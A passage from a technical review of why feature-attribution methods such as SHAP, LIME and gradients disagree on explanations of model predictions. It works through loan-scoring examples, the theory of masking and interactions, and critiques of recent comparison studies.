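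Roy and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on models that predict software defects, using the feature, rank and sign agreement scores of Krishna and colleagues. They then combined the two explanations into one that gives more weight to the features both methods picked.

Aswani and Shetty studied models that summarize news. They took 500 BBC articles and 500 from CNN and the Daily Mail, and explained each summary with DeepLIFT, LIME, attention and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They then added up the attributions of the words in each sentence. Comparing all six pairs of methods on each article gives 6,000 comparisons. They found significant disagreement among the four methods, even though sentences are much coarser features than words.

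They also report that disagreement fell significantly when they split each article into segments of related sentences and explained a summary of each segment. But a segment has fewer sentences than an article, so lists of the same length overlap more by chance. The methods also explain a different summary, one of a segment instead of the whole article. The drop in disagreement therefore doesn't show that the methods would conflict less about the original summary.

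### Rankings averaged over many predictions

Several studies from 2026 measure how well SHAP and LIME agree by comparing their overall feature rankings. For each method, they average the size of every feature's attribution over a sample of instances and rank the features by that average. This comparison gives little information about how often the methods conflict on a single prediction.

An invented example with two loan applicants shows why. The numbers are the points that each method attributes to each feature:

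| | SHAP: loan length | SHAP: debt | LIME: loan length | LIME: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Applicant 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The methods name different main reasons for both applicants, yet their averages are identical.

Two methods' overall rankings can also conflict when the methods disagree about only one applicant. Suppose SHAP and LIME both attribute 5 points to loan length and 4 to debt for nine applicants out of ten. For the tenth, SHAP's values are the same, but LIME attributes 30 points to debt instead of 4. LIME's average for debt is then 6.6, so LIME ranks debt above loan length overall, while SHAP ranks it below.

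Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts loan defaults from 17 features, trained on a public dataset of 32,581 applications. SHAP's feature ranking is an average over 100 applicants, and LIME's is an average over 50. The two top-ten lists share eight features. Kendall's coefficient for those eight is 0.43: the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs of features in the same order and eight in the opposite order.

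Pratama and Tseng conclude that the methods agree on which features matter but not on their order. The top-ten lists have an overlap of 0.80, and the coefficient for order is 0.43, but the difference in agreement is smaller than these figures suggest. Two random top-ten lists from 17 features already have an average overlap of 0.59. Corrected for chance in the same way as Fleiss' kappa, the observed overlap becomes 0.51, not far from 0.43. Neither result is strong evidence of agreement, because random lists would share eight or more features about 5% of the time, and random orders of eight features would give a coefficient at least this far from zero 18% of the time.

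The coefficient also leaves out the worst mismatch. LIME ranks outright home ownership first, but SHAP ranks it eleventh, so it is not among the eight shared features. The two top-three lists share one feature, and random lists would share at least one nearly half the time.

Pratama and Tseng also used SHAP to rank the features for each of the five smaller models that make up their model. These five rankings were more alike, with an average overlap of 0.86 and an average Kendall's coefficient of 0.78, so in this study changing the explanation method altered the order of the features more than changing the model did.

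Their data also show that averaging absolute values hides the direction of a feature's effect. The applicant's income was SHAP's third most important feature overall, but its sign was the same for only 53 of the 100 applicants, so it raised the predicted risk for about half of them and lowered it for the other half. The averages also can't show whether LIME and SHAP gave the same sign for any one applicant, which an applicant who asks about a refusal would want to know.

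Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, compared overall rankings of 12 features, with LIME's ranking taken over 150 patients. They report the highest correlation between any two methods as 0.11 in the introduction, but as 0.24, between SHAP and LIME, in the abstract and the results. They give a p-value of 0.737 for the 0.24 correlation. With 12 features, that p-value fits a correlation of 0.11, while a correlation of 0.24 would have a p-value of about 0.45. So at least one number in the results is wrong, and the correct correlation for SHAP and LIME may be 0.11.

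Both figures are low, but they are weak evidence. As Kishore and Navaneethan acknowledge, a correlation across 12 features has to exceed 0.576 to be statistically significant, so the test could only have detected fairly strong agreement. The overall ranking also combines patients from clinical records with respondents to a telephone survey that included no blood tests. The software filled in the same median blood-sugar values for every survey respondent, so a feature that is decisive for patients with real measurements can look unimportant on average. The lowest correlation in the paper, −0.46, is between SHAP and permutation importance, which measures how much the whole model's accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled. Permutation importance doesn't explain single predictions, so this is not a conflict between two local explanations.

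Ay Gul (2026), in *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, used models to predict gaze direction from electrical signals around the eyes. Ay Gul averaged SHAP results over test data to get an overall ranking, and used LIME to explain selected examples that the model had classified correctly. Ay Gul treats the rank correlation between the two methods as support for the explanations.

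Rank correlation is a poor measure of agreement for these data, whether it is high or low. The 34 features include the mean, median, quartiles, and first and last values of the same tenth of a second of signal, which will usually be close together when a person's gaze is steady. If SHAP ranks the mean first and LIME ranks the median first, the rankings differ but the explanations are practically equivalent. The task was also very easy, since the average signals from the two recording channels were enough to identify every gaze direction without error.

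### From average scores to conflict rates

The same average agreement score can correspond to different conflict rates. Suppose two methods have an average feature agreement of 0.8 on the top five of seven features, and any score below 0.75 counts as a conflict. The conflict rate is zero if every instance scores 0.8, but 50% if half the instances score 0.6 and the other half score 1.

The average does set limits, though. Let $m$ be the average score, $t$ the threshold and $s$ the conflict rate. Conflicting instances score less than $t$, and the others score at most 1, so $m\le st+(1-s)$. Rearranged, this gives an upper limit:

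$$s\le\frac{1-m}{1-t}$$

For a lower limit, let $L$ be the lowest possible score. Conflicting instances score at least $L$ and the others at least $t$, so

$$s\ge\frac{t-m}{t-L}$$

With 11 top words, feature agreement and rank agreement can only be multiples of 1/11. The lowest score that avoids a conflict is therefore 9/11, or about 0.82, and this replaces $t$ in the lower limit.

The table applies these limits to the published averages, with Krishna and colleagues' thresholds of 0.75 for agreement scores and 0.5 for rank correlation.

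| Study, data and model | Methods | Instances | Score | Result | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues: COMPAS, neural network | all 15 pairs | 1,198 | rank correlation | negative for multiple defendants in 14 pairs | above zero for 14 pairs |
| Same: AG News, LSTM | gradient, gradient times input | 7,600 | feature agreement, top 11 | 0.61 | at least 25% |
| Same: AG News, LSTM | most pairs | 7,600 | rank agreement, top 11 | below 0.1 | at least 88% |
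| Same: photograph segments, ResNet-18 | LIME, KernelSHAP | 1,449 | rank correlation | 0.90 | at most 20% |
| Same: photograph segments, ResNet-18 | LIME, KernelSHAP | 1,449 | signed rank agreement | 0.82 | at most 72% |
| Same: photograph pixels, ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 1,449 | rank correlation | 0.001 | at least 33% |
| Aswani and Shetty: news articles, two summarizers | DeepLIFT, LIME, SHAP, attention | 1,000 | four scores | significant disagreement | no limit without the averages |
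| Pratama and Tseng: loan applications, combined model | SHAP, LIME | 100 and 50, averaged | top-10 overlap; Kendall | 0.80; 0.43 | unknown, overall rankings only |
| Kishore and Navaneethan: diabetes, combined model | SHAP, LIME | 150 for LIME, averaged | rank correlation | 0.11 or 0.24 | unknown, overall rankings only |

The limits on the conflict rate are wide, but some are informative. Most pairs of methods conflict on almost every news item if the order of the top words has to match. LIME and KernelSHAP conflict on at most a fifth of the photographs by rank correlation, but for the same explanations the upper limit is 72% by signed rank agreement.

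Pooling all the comparisons into one rate wouldn't help. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of the comparisons come from one news classifier, so the pooled rate would mostly describe that classifier. It would also depend on which methods they included. Including another close relative of the plain gradient would add a pair that agrees strongly, and including another method like L2X would add several that don't.

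The most consistent finding is that methods with similar calculations agree more, but how well two methods agree on one kind of data doesn't reliably predict how well they agree on another. The plain gradient and gradient times input consistently disagreed on COMPAS but were one of the better-matched pairs on news. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs but probably below 0.6 on news.

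The data matter just as much for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as requesting a smaller loan. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) covers more than 192,000 of them and reports very high disagreement between methods. The dataset's characteristics and the type of algorithm seemed to be the main causes.

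## Why two correctly computed explanations can differ

Two explanation methods can conflict even if neither makes an error. With unlimited random samples, rerunning LIME, SHAP or any of the others would give the same result each time. Krishna and colleagues' experiment came close to this condition, and the methods still conflicted. The remaining differences arise because the methods measure different things about the model.

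### A linear model

For a linear model $f(x)=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j$, the plain gradient attributes $w_j$ to feature $j$. SHAP attributes $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$, where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average in the reference data. If $x_j$ is below this average, $x_j-\bar x_j$ is negative, so the two attributions have opposite signs, whether $w_j$ is positive or negative.

The lender's formula from the first section, 2 + 1 × (loan length) + 15 × (existing debt), shows how a gradient and a SHAP explanation can differ and both be correct. Suppose a second applicant wants a 12-month loan and owes half a month's income. This applicant scores 21.5, while the average applicant, with an 18-month loan and one month's income in debt, scores 35. The gradient is 1 for loan length and 15 for debt, because an extra month on the loan would raise the score by 1 and an extra month's income in debt would raise it by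 15. The SHAP values are −6 for loan length and −7.5 for debt, because this applicant's shorter loan and lower debt together put the score 13.5 points below average.

Sign conflicts of this kind are common. If a feature's values are spread symmetrically around the average, half of all instances are below it. Sign agreement between the gradient and SHAP then averages 0.5 over all features, the same as if each sign were chosen by coin toss, although both methods describe the model perfectly.

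Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found a similar split on real data. They trained a linear regression to predict life expectancy from 20 features of each country, and explained 100 predictions with seven methods. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion (which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output) used zero as the reference, so they returned the weights multiplied by the feature values, $w_jx_j$, instead of $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$. The gradient methods split into the same two groups in Krishna and colleagues' results on COMPAS.

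For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that return the weights themselves, because they think a linear explanation should reproduce a model that is itself linear. These methods suit someone who wants to know what changing a feature would do. But an applicant who asks why their score is above average needs each weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, and that product fails Han and colleagues' criterion. The recommendation therefore depends on the user asking the first question.

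In more complicated models, the methods differ in how they represent an absent feature, how much of an interaction they credit to each feature, and which inputs they approximate the model over.

### Masking and shares of interactions

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two choices with a functional decomposition, which splits a prediction into the effects of single features and of groups of features.

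The decomposition starts from a masking rule, which determines the model's output $F_S(x)$ when only the features in a set $S$ are known. There are three common rules:

| Masking | Where absent features get their values | $F_S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | one reference input $b$ | $F(x_S,b_{-S})$ |
| Marginal | the data, ignoring the known features | $\mathbb{E}[F(x_S,X_{-S})]$ |
| Conditional | the data, given the known features | $\mathbb{E}[F(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ |

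Here $-S$ stands for the features outside $S$. Interventional SHAP uses marginal masking, and observational SHAP uses conditional masking. The effect of a group of features is the output when they are known, minus the effects of all smaller groups within it:

$$f_S(x)=F_S(x)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}f_T(x)$$

The effect of the empty set is the average output (or the output at $b$). The effect of a single feature is how far the output moves when that feature alone becomes known. The effect of two features is what the pair adds beyond their separate effects. All the effects sum to the prediction.

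A method then has to decide how much of each group's effect to credit to feature $i$:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x)+\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\ge 2}c_S\,f_S(x)$$

The share $c_S$ can be 0, $1/|S|$ or 1. With a share of 0, the attribution is the change from switching feature $i$ on while all other features are absent. With a share of 1, it is the change from switching feature $i$ off while all other features are present, which is what occlusion measures. SHAP averages over all orders, which gives each member of the group an equal share, $1/|S|$.

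Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use this decomposition to work out where differences come from. Their Theorem 1 covers two methods, A and B, with the same masking. Because both include the single-feature effect in full, it cancels:

$$\phi_i^A-\phi_i^B=\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\ge 2}\big(c_S^A-c_S^B\big)f_S(x)$$

So methods with the same masking can differ only through interactions. If there are none, they give identical attributions.

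Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model:

$$f=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$$

$X_1$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given $X_3$, $X_4$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X_3$ and variance 1. The average output is 0.

Under marginal masking, the three shares give $X_1$ an attribution of 0, $1.5x_1x_2$ or $3x_1x_2$. For an input with $x_1=2$ and the other three features at 1, the prediction is 9 and the attributions are:

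| Share of the interaction | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal (SHAP) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

$X_1$ gets 0 in the first row because, when $X_2$ is unknown, a high $X_1$ is as likely to lower the output as to raise it. It gets 6 in the last row because, when $X_2$ is known to be 1, replacing $X_1$ with its average would lower the output by 6. Both statements about the model are true. Only SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction, since the first row leaves out the interaction and the last row counts it twice. The two most important features are $X_4$ and $X_3$ in the first row but $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the others, so the first row has zero feature agreement with each of the others on the top two.

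With $x_1=0.01$ instead of 2, the three attributions for $X_1$ are 0, 0.015 and 0.03, so they practically agree even though the model contains the same interaction. The plain gradient for $X_1$ is 3 at both inputs.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, proved that if SHAP disagrees with methods that credit none or all of each interaction, and all of them use the same reference data, the model must contain interactions. They argue that these methods are trustworthy only when they agree, and they treat agreement as equivalent to the model having no interactions. But the methods also agree on a single prediction when the interactions happen to be close to zero there, so a user can't infer from that agreement that the model has none.

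The choice of masking changes these results too. The next table gives the attribution of $X_1$ at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, first with marginal masking and then with two fixed references, both of which have $X_1=0$:

| Reference for $X_2$ | None | Equal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, 1 or −1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Fixed at 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed at −1 | −6 | 0 | 6 |

If the reference has the same $X_2$ as the instance, raising $X_1$ to 2 adds 6 points in any order, so the shares make no difference. If the reference has $X_2=-1$, raising $X_1$ first lowers the output by 6, so even the sign of $X_1$'s attribution depends on the share. The marginal attributions are the averages of the attributions for these two fixed references.

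A single word's attribution can change sign in the same way. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that rates film reviews. The attribution of "but" is negative when interactions are left out, and positive when the word is credited with either an equal share or all of each interaction it is part of. On its own, "but" lowers the rating slightly, but next to "bad" or "enjoyable" it signals that the criticism will be reversed.

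### Features that depend on each other

The second source of difference in Herbinger and colleagues' model involves $X_3$ and $X_4$. The formula simply adds them, so under marginal masking $X_4$ gets $2x_4$ whatever the share. Under conditional masking, knowing $X_4$ also says something about $X_3$. With no share of interactions, $X_4$ therefore gets

$$2x_4+\mathbb{E}[X_3\mid X_4=x_4]$$

When $x_4=1$, $X_3$ is 1 with probability 0.88 and −1 with probability 0.12, so its expected value is 0.76 and the attribution of $X_4$ rises from 2 to 2.76.

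Theorem 3 expresses this difference in general terms. Take two methods with the same shares, one using conditional and the other marginal masking. The difference between their attributions is what the same calculation returns when it uses $\delta(x,S)$ in place of the model's masked output:

$$\delta(x,S)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_S(X_{-S})-1)\,F(x_S,X_{-S})\big]$$

The expectation uses marginal masking. The ratio $r_S$ is the probability (or density) of the absent features' values given the known features, divided by their marginal probability (or density). At $x_4=1$, this ratio is 0.88/0.5 = 1.76 for $X_3=1$ and 0.12/0.5 = 0.24 for $X_3=-1$. Reweighting by these ratios raises the average output by 0.76, the difference found above. If the features are independent, every ratio is 1 and the difference disappears.

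The definitions also give the attributions for the other shares. With $x_3=x_4=1$, they are:

| Masking | Share of the interaction | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | any | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional | none | 3 | 2.76 |
| Conditional | equal | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Conditional | all | 0.24 | 0 |

$X_4$ ranks above $X_3$ under marginal masking and below it under conditional masking. In the last row, $X_4$ gets $2(x_4-x_3)$, which is zero here because $X_4$ has the value that $X_3$ predicts. Herbinger and colleagues' table lists $2x_4+\mathbb{E}[X_3\mid x_4]$ for this case as well, an expression that doesn't follow from their definition.

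Under conditional masking, the share matters for $X_4$ even though the formula contains no interaction between $X_3$ and $X_4$. The two features carry overlapping information, so learning both changes the expected output by less than the sum of their separate effects. This overlap appears in the decomposition as an interaction of −2.76. Theorem 1 still holds, but a developer who sees conditional attributions differ can't conclude that the model combines the features, because they may only be correlated in the data.

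Conditional masking can give a high attribution to a feature that the model ignores. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to data with four features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, conditional attributions without interactions were about equally high for all four.

That would mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. It would be less misleading for an auditor who wants to infer the likely decision from a person's value for some feature. The weakness of marginal masking is that it tests the model on combinations that rarely occur. In the example, it sets $X_3$ to −1 half the time, although $X_3$ is −1 in only 12% of inputs with $X_4=1$. The training data would contain few such inputs for a model to learn from.

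### The neighborhood of the instance

The decomposition doesn't fully cover LIME, which gives more weight to artificial inputs close to the instance, and it covers gradient methods only in part. Han and colleagues include both by treating eight methods as linear approximations of the model. The methods differ in the inputs over which the approximation has to hold, which Han and colleagues call the neighborhood, and in how they measure its error:

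| Method | Neighborhood |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the instance plus vanishingly small random noise |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | the instance plus normal random noise |
| Integrated Gradients | the straight line from zero to the instance |
| Gradient times input | the last stretch of that line |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | copies of the instance with some features set to zero, weighted differently by each method |

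C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise. It fits the model's outputs, while SmoothGrad averages gradients, but the two give the same explanation with unlimited samples and the same noise. The LIME in the last row is also a simplified version, without the bins that the default software uses for tabular data.

The neighborhood also affects how much of an interaction a feature gets. Suppose this simplified LIME explains the model above at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$. It sets random features to zero and weights each copy by LIME's usual formula with bandwidth $\nu$, counting the features set to zero. The attribution of $X_1$ works out as

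$$\frac{6}{1+e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

LIME attributes 5.28 to each feature at a bandwidth of 0.5 and 3.73 at a bandwidth of 1. The attribution approaches 3, SHAP's equal share, as the bandwidth grows, and 6, the full interaction, as it shrinks. A user who changes LIME's bandwidth therefore also changes how much of an interaction each feature receives, probably without intending to.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for these approximations. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighborhood, its worst-case error in some other neighborhood is at least $d$.

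One example is the function from the first section that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. On inputs from 0 to 2, the best straight line is $0.25+0.5x$, which is never off by more than 0.25, so $d$ is 0.25 if the error is the absolute difference. The gradient at an input of 2 corresponds to a flat line at 1, which matches the function exactly near 2 but is off by 1 at an input of 0. The sloping line therefore has a smaller maximum error over the whole range, although it is less accurate near 2.

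The theorem holds because an explanation with an error below $d$ everywhere would beat the best linear formula, which is impossible. Its error must therefore be at least $d$ at some input, and any neighborhood containing that input can serve as the second neighborhood. The theorem rules out a method that is best for every neighborhood, but the second neighborhood may be one that nobody cares about. It also doesn't predict how often popular methods conflict. For a linear model $d$ is zero, so the theorem doesn't explain the conflict between the gradient and SHAP in the lender's formula.

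Han and colleagues showed how this affects tests of explanations in an experiment on a neural network for the life-expectancy data. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set the features to zero, the methods that use zero as a reference did best. When they added random noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the test that resembled its own calculation, so neither test can show which group is better in general.

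### Changing only the replacement

Masking alone can reverse an explanation. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this on a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, which they trained and tested on about 450 images from eleven floods. To explain a prediction, they replaced one small square of the image at a time and measured how far the average probability of water fell in the rest of the predicted water area. A fall means the square supported the prediction, and a rise means the square counted against it.

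One study kept the network and the calculation the same and tried five replacements for a square of the radar image: the darkest value in the radar data, the average value of dry background, a random value typical of the square's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the square's own pixels in random order.

With the darkest value as the replacement, nearly everything seemed to support the prediction, and dry background seemed to support it most. Water is dark in radar images, so this replacement adds something that looks like water as well as removing a piece of background.

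The background average gave mixed results. In one group of images, with wide rivers and large stretches of water, water supported the prediction and background counted against it. Shuffling the pixels within the squares instead reversed the signs. Shuffling keeps the brightness values but destroys edges, so it mainly tests how much the network relies on a clear boundary between water and land. The random value and the patch from another image mostly gave results close to the background average, probably because most of the data is background.

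Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the images into five groups based partly on the images' results with the background average, so the sorting itself produces some of the contrast between groups. But the reversal occurs within one group, where only the replacement changed. Random variation between runs probably didn't cause it, since they averaged repeated runs for the replacements that involve chance.

The size and shape of the replaced area also affected the attributions. Larger squares got larger attributions because they changed more of the image. A narrow river got a different attribution as part of a large square than as part of a patch that followed its banks.

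They then removed the most important regions first and checked how quickly the network's accuracy fell. No replacement gave the most faithful explanations in every group. Explanations based on the darkest value did poorly throughout, since accuracy hardly fell until most of the supposedly important regions had been removed. Shuffling did well in images with small or narrow bodies of water and badly in images with large ones.

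This test has the same limitation as Han and colleagues' tests, because removing a region means replacing it with something. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried random noise, but the network classified every noisy region as water. They settled on replacing water with average background and background with average water, so the test masks regions partly in the same way as one of the five methods it evaluates.

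### Which differences count as disagreement

If methods answer different questions, it is debatable whether they disagree. Herbinger and colleagues take a middle position. They compare local explanations only with other local explanations, and attributions for single features only with each other. Within these comparisons, they count any difference caused by masking or by the share of interactions as disagreement. They exclude comparisons between local and global explanations because these describe different aspects of a model. But the same could be said of differences in masking and shares, since the values 0, 3 and 6 for $X_1$ also describe different aspects of the model.

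On a stricter view, two methods disagree only if their results differ under matched settings. Both must explain the same output, use the same masking, reference data and neighborhood, and give each feature the same share of interactions. This rule is useful for finding errors. If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP give different values with the same reference data and masking, either the software has a fault or KernelSHAP needs more samples.

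Requiring all settings to match would make the definition of disagreement too narrow. Two correct calculations with the same settings must give the same result, so correct explanations could never disagree. Most of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues recorded would no longer count as disagreements, but the data scientists who ran into them would still have to decide which explanation to use.

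The main objection to the strict view is that people who receive explanations usually see only the outputs. The applicant with the 48-month loan would get a letter giving either loan length or debt as the main reason, depending on the lender's reference data. If the letter names only the reason, the applicant cannot tell that these are answers to different questions. Yet loan length suggests asking for a shorter loan, while debt suggests paying off debt first.

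*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports this objection with an argument from learning theory. It concludes that a recipient can't deduce anything tangible about a complex model from a single local explanation, unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. For example, a gradient of zero fits both a model that ignores the feature and the function that rises to 1 and then stays level. The result applies only to recipients with no further knowledge, so an explanation may still be a useful hint to a developer who knows the model well.

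Sarpong and Commey say the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties someone wants an explanation to have. Laberge and colleagues also expect methods to differ and call this "not necessarily an issue", but they consider it critical once people base decisions on an explanation or use one to justify a decision about someone else. These positions are compatible, because a lender still has to choose which comparison its letters will make even if there is no fact about which attribution is correct.

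The strict view is therefore right that two explanations can conflict without either method having made an error, but the objection is also right that the conflict could mislead a recipient. Conflict rates are relevant to that risk. For example, the gradient and SHAP can very often give opposite signs on a linear model even though neither method has made an error.

Stating the settings would help but wouldn't always reconcile the explanations. For a linear model, anyone who knows the average loan length can convert the gradient of 1 into SHAP's −6. When features interact, no such conversion exists. A SHAP value of 3 for $X_1$ could be its half of an interaction worth 6, or an effect of $X_1$ alone, and knowing that the method was SHAP with marginal masking isn't enough to tell which.

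## Which predictions the conflicts fall on

Two explanation methods can agree on the main reason for refusing one applicant and disagree on the next, even when their settings stay the same. Conflicts are possible because methods differ in how they mask features, how they divide interactions among features, and which neighborhood around the instance they use, but whether a conflict occurs depends on the instance. It is more likely when attributions are nearly tied, when the instance is far from the reference data, when an interaction affects the prediction, or when the model is nonlinear near the instance.

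### Nearly tied attributions

Suppose two methods differ by at most 2 points on each feature. If one attributes 30 points to loan length and 15 to debt, the other attributes at least 28 to loan length and at most 17 to debt, so both rank loan length first. But if one attributes 16 to loan length and 15 to debt, the other might attribute 14 to loan length and 17 to debt, which makes debt the main reason instead.

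If two methods' scores for each feature differ by at most $e$, the methods can rank two features in opposite orders only when the gap between those features' scores is less than $2e$. The same difference between methods can therefore change the ranking for one applicant but not for another. Random variation between runs of a single method can also reverse the order of two features with nearly equal scores.

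Which ties matter depends on the agreement score. A tie between the first and second features can lower rank agreement but not feature agreement on the top three. Feature agreement on the top three can drop when the third and fourth features are tied. Sign agreement is most easily lost for attributions close to zero.

### Distance from the reference data

In the lender's original formula, SHAP's attribution to loan length keeps growing as the loan gets longer, while LIME's stops growing once the loan is in the top bin. For applicants who owe 2.5 months' income, the attributions are:

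| Loan length | SHAP: loan length | SHAP: debt | LIME: loan length | LIME: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 18 | 22.5 | 24 | 30 |
| 84 months | 66 | 22.5 | 24 | 30 |

Both methods name debt as the main reason for the 36-month loan. SHAP switches to loan length above 40.5 months, and LIME never does.

Marginal and conditional masking can also differ more at extreme feature values. In the previous section's model with four features, the two attributions of $X_4$ without interactions are equal when $X_4$ is 0, differ by 0.76 when it is 1, and differ by almost 1 when it is 3. Herbinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of hourly bike rentals, where the two kinds of masking differed most at low and high values of temperature and humidity.

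Conflicts don't simply become more common with distance from the reference data, because SHAP attributions shrink close to it and produce near-ties. For example, an applicant with a 19-month loan and debt equal to 1.05 months' income gets 1 point for loan length and 0.75 for debt. If the average loan in the reference data were 18.5 months instead of 18, loan length would get 0.5 and debt would become the main reason.

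### An active interaction

Suppose the lender adds 12 points if both the loan is longer than 24 months and the debt is above 1.5 months' income, and 27 points for a recent missed payment. The reference is one applicant with an 18-month loan, debt equal to one month's income and no missed payment. When the 12 points apply, SHAP assigns 6 to loan length and 6 to debt, while occlusion assigns all 12 to each.

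Two applicants want 36-month loans and have each missed a payment, but they owe different amounts:

| Debt | Method | Loan length | Existing debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 months' income | SHAP | 18 | 6 | 27 |
| 1.4 months' income | Occlusion | 18 | 6 | 27 |
| 1.8 months' income | SHAP | 24 | 18 | 27 |
| 1.8 months' income | Occlusion | 30 | 24 | 27 |

The methods agree exactly on the applicant with the smaller debt, because the extra 12 points don't apply. For the other applicant, SHAP ranks the missed payment first, while occlusion ranks loan length first. The methods can still agree on the top-ranked feature when the extra points apply. If a missed payment added 40 points, for example, it would rank first under both.

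### A bend near the instance

A bend near the instance can change LIME's attributions without changing the plain gradient. Suppose each month's income of debt adds 15 points up to two months, and further debt adds nothing. Consider a simplified LIME that draws debts up to one month's income above or below the applicant's own, weights them equally and fits a straight line. The attributions, in points per unit of each feature, are:

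| Applicant's debt | Gradient: loan length | Gradient: debt | LIME: loan length | LIME: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month's income | 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 2.5 months' income | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 months' income | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both methods rank debt first for the applicant with the smallest debt and loan length first for the applicant with the largest debt. They conflict on the middle applicant because LIME's neighborhood, from 1.5 to 3.5 months, includes some of the slope below two months.

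With these settings, the methods conflict whenever the debt is between 2 and about 2.7 months' income. Doubling the width of the neighborhood doubles the width of this band. The conflict rate is the share of applicants inside the band, so two lenders with the same model and methods can have very different conflict rates if their applicants differ.

### Cloud sessions and hepatitis patients

The most direct published evidence on near-ties comes from Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. Their system uses eight features, such as the reputation of the user's IP address, to flag suspicious activity on Amazon's cloud platform. They report that LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three features in 457 of 500 high-risk cases (91.4%). In most of the 43 conflicts, SHAP gave nearly equal values to request rate and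 device trustworthiness.

These two features rank third and fourth in the paper's example of a SHAP explanation, so a near-tie between them could easily change the top three. Chance can't explain the high agreement, because two random sets of three features drawn from eight are identical only once in 56 times.

But the two methods were probably applied to different models. Pandey and colleagues used LIME on an isolation forest, which flags records that look unusual. The only SHAP calculation they describe is for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and they state that SHAP's tree software is incompatible with the isolation forest. They also interpret the result as consistency "across model architectures". If the SHAP explanations were for XGBoost, some of the 43 conflicts may reflect differences between the models, and the 91.4% doesn't measure how often two explanations of the same prediction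 agree.

The data also made agreement more likely. They were synthetic, and each risk label corresponded to a range of a score that was mostly a weighted sum of the same eight features. A model that learns such a score has few feature interactions for the methods to treat differently.

Even without these problems, the result wouldn't establish that near-ties made conflicts more likely. Establishing that would require knowing how many of the 457 agreeing cases had near-ties. With near-ties in all 43 conflicts, conflicts would make up half of the cases with near-ties if 43 agreeing cases also had them, but only a tenth if 387 did.

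*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compared the top five of 12 features under SHAP and LIME for each of five models and four classes, making 20 comparisons. The data covered 615 people, classed as donors or as patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. The two methods' top fives shared between one and four features, and chance alone would give an average of 2.1.

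| Model | Average number of shared features |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.50 |
| Support vector machine | 3.00 |
| XGBoost | 3.50 |
| LightGBM | 3.75 |
| Random forest | 4.00 |

The average number of shared features per model was 3.0 for cirrhosis, 3.2 for fibrosis, and 3.6 for both donors and hepatitis. The gap between cirrhosis and hepatitis is only three shared features in total across the five models.

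For each model, Alalawi compared LIME's explanation of one representative person per class with a single SHAP ranking averaged over 50 people and all four classes, so these are not instance-level comparisons. The differences between classes come entirely from changes in LIME's list. But SHAP's ranking also changes by class. In both boosted-tree models, the enzyme cholinesterase ranks first for cirrhosis, although another enzyme, AST, ranks first overall. The overlap could therefore be low for a cirrhosis patient even if SHAP and LIME would agree about that patient.

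The results by model are also hard to interpret, but they do not suggest that simple models are safer, since logistic regression, the simplest of the five, had the lowest overlap.

### Dividing the inputs into regions

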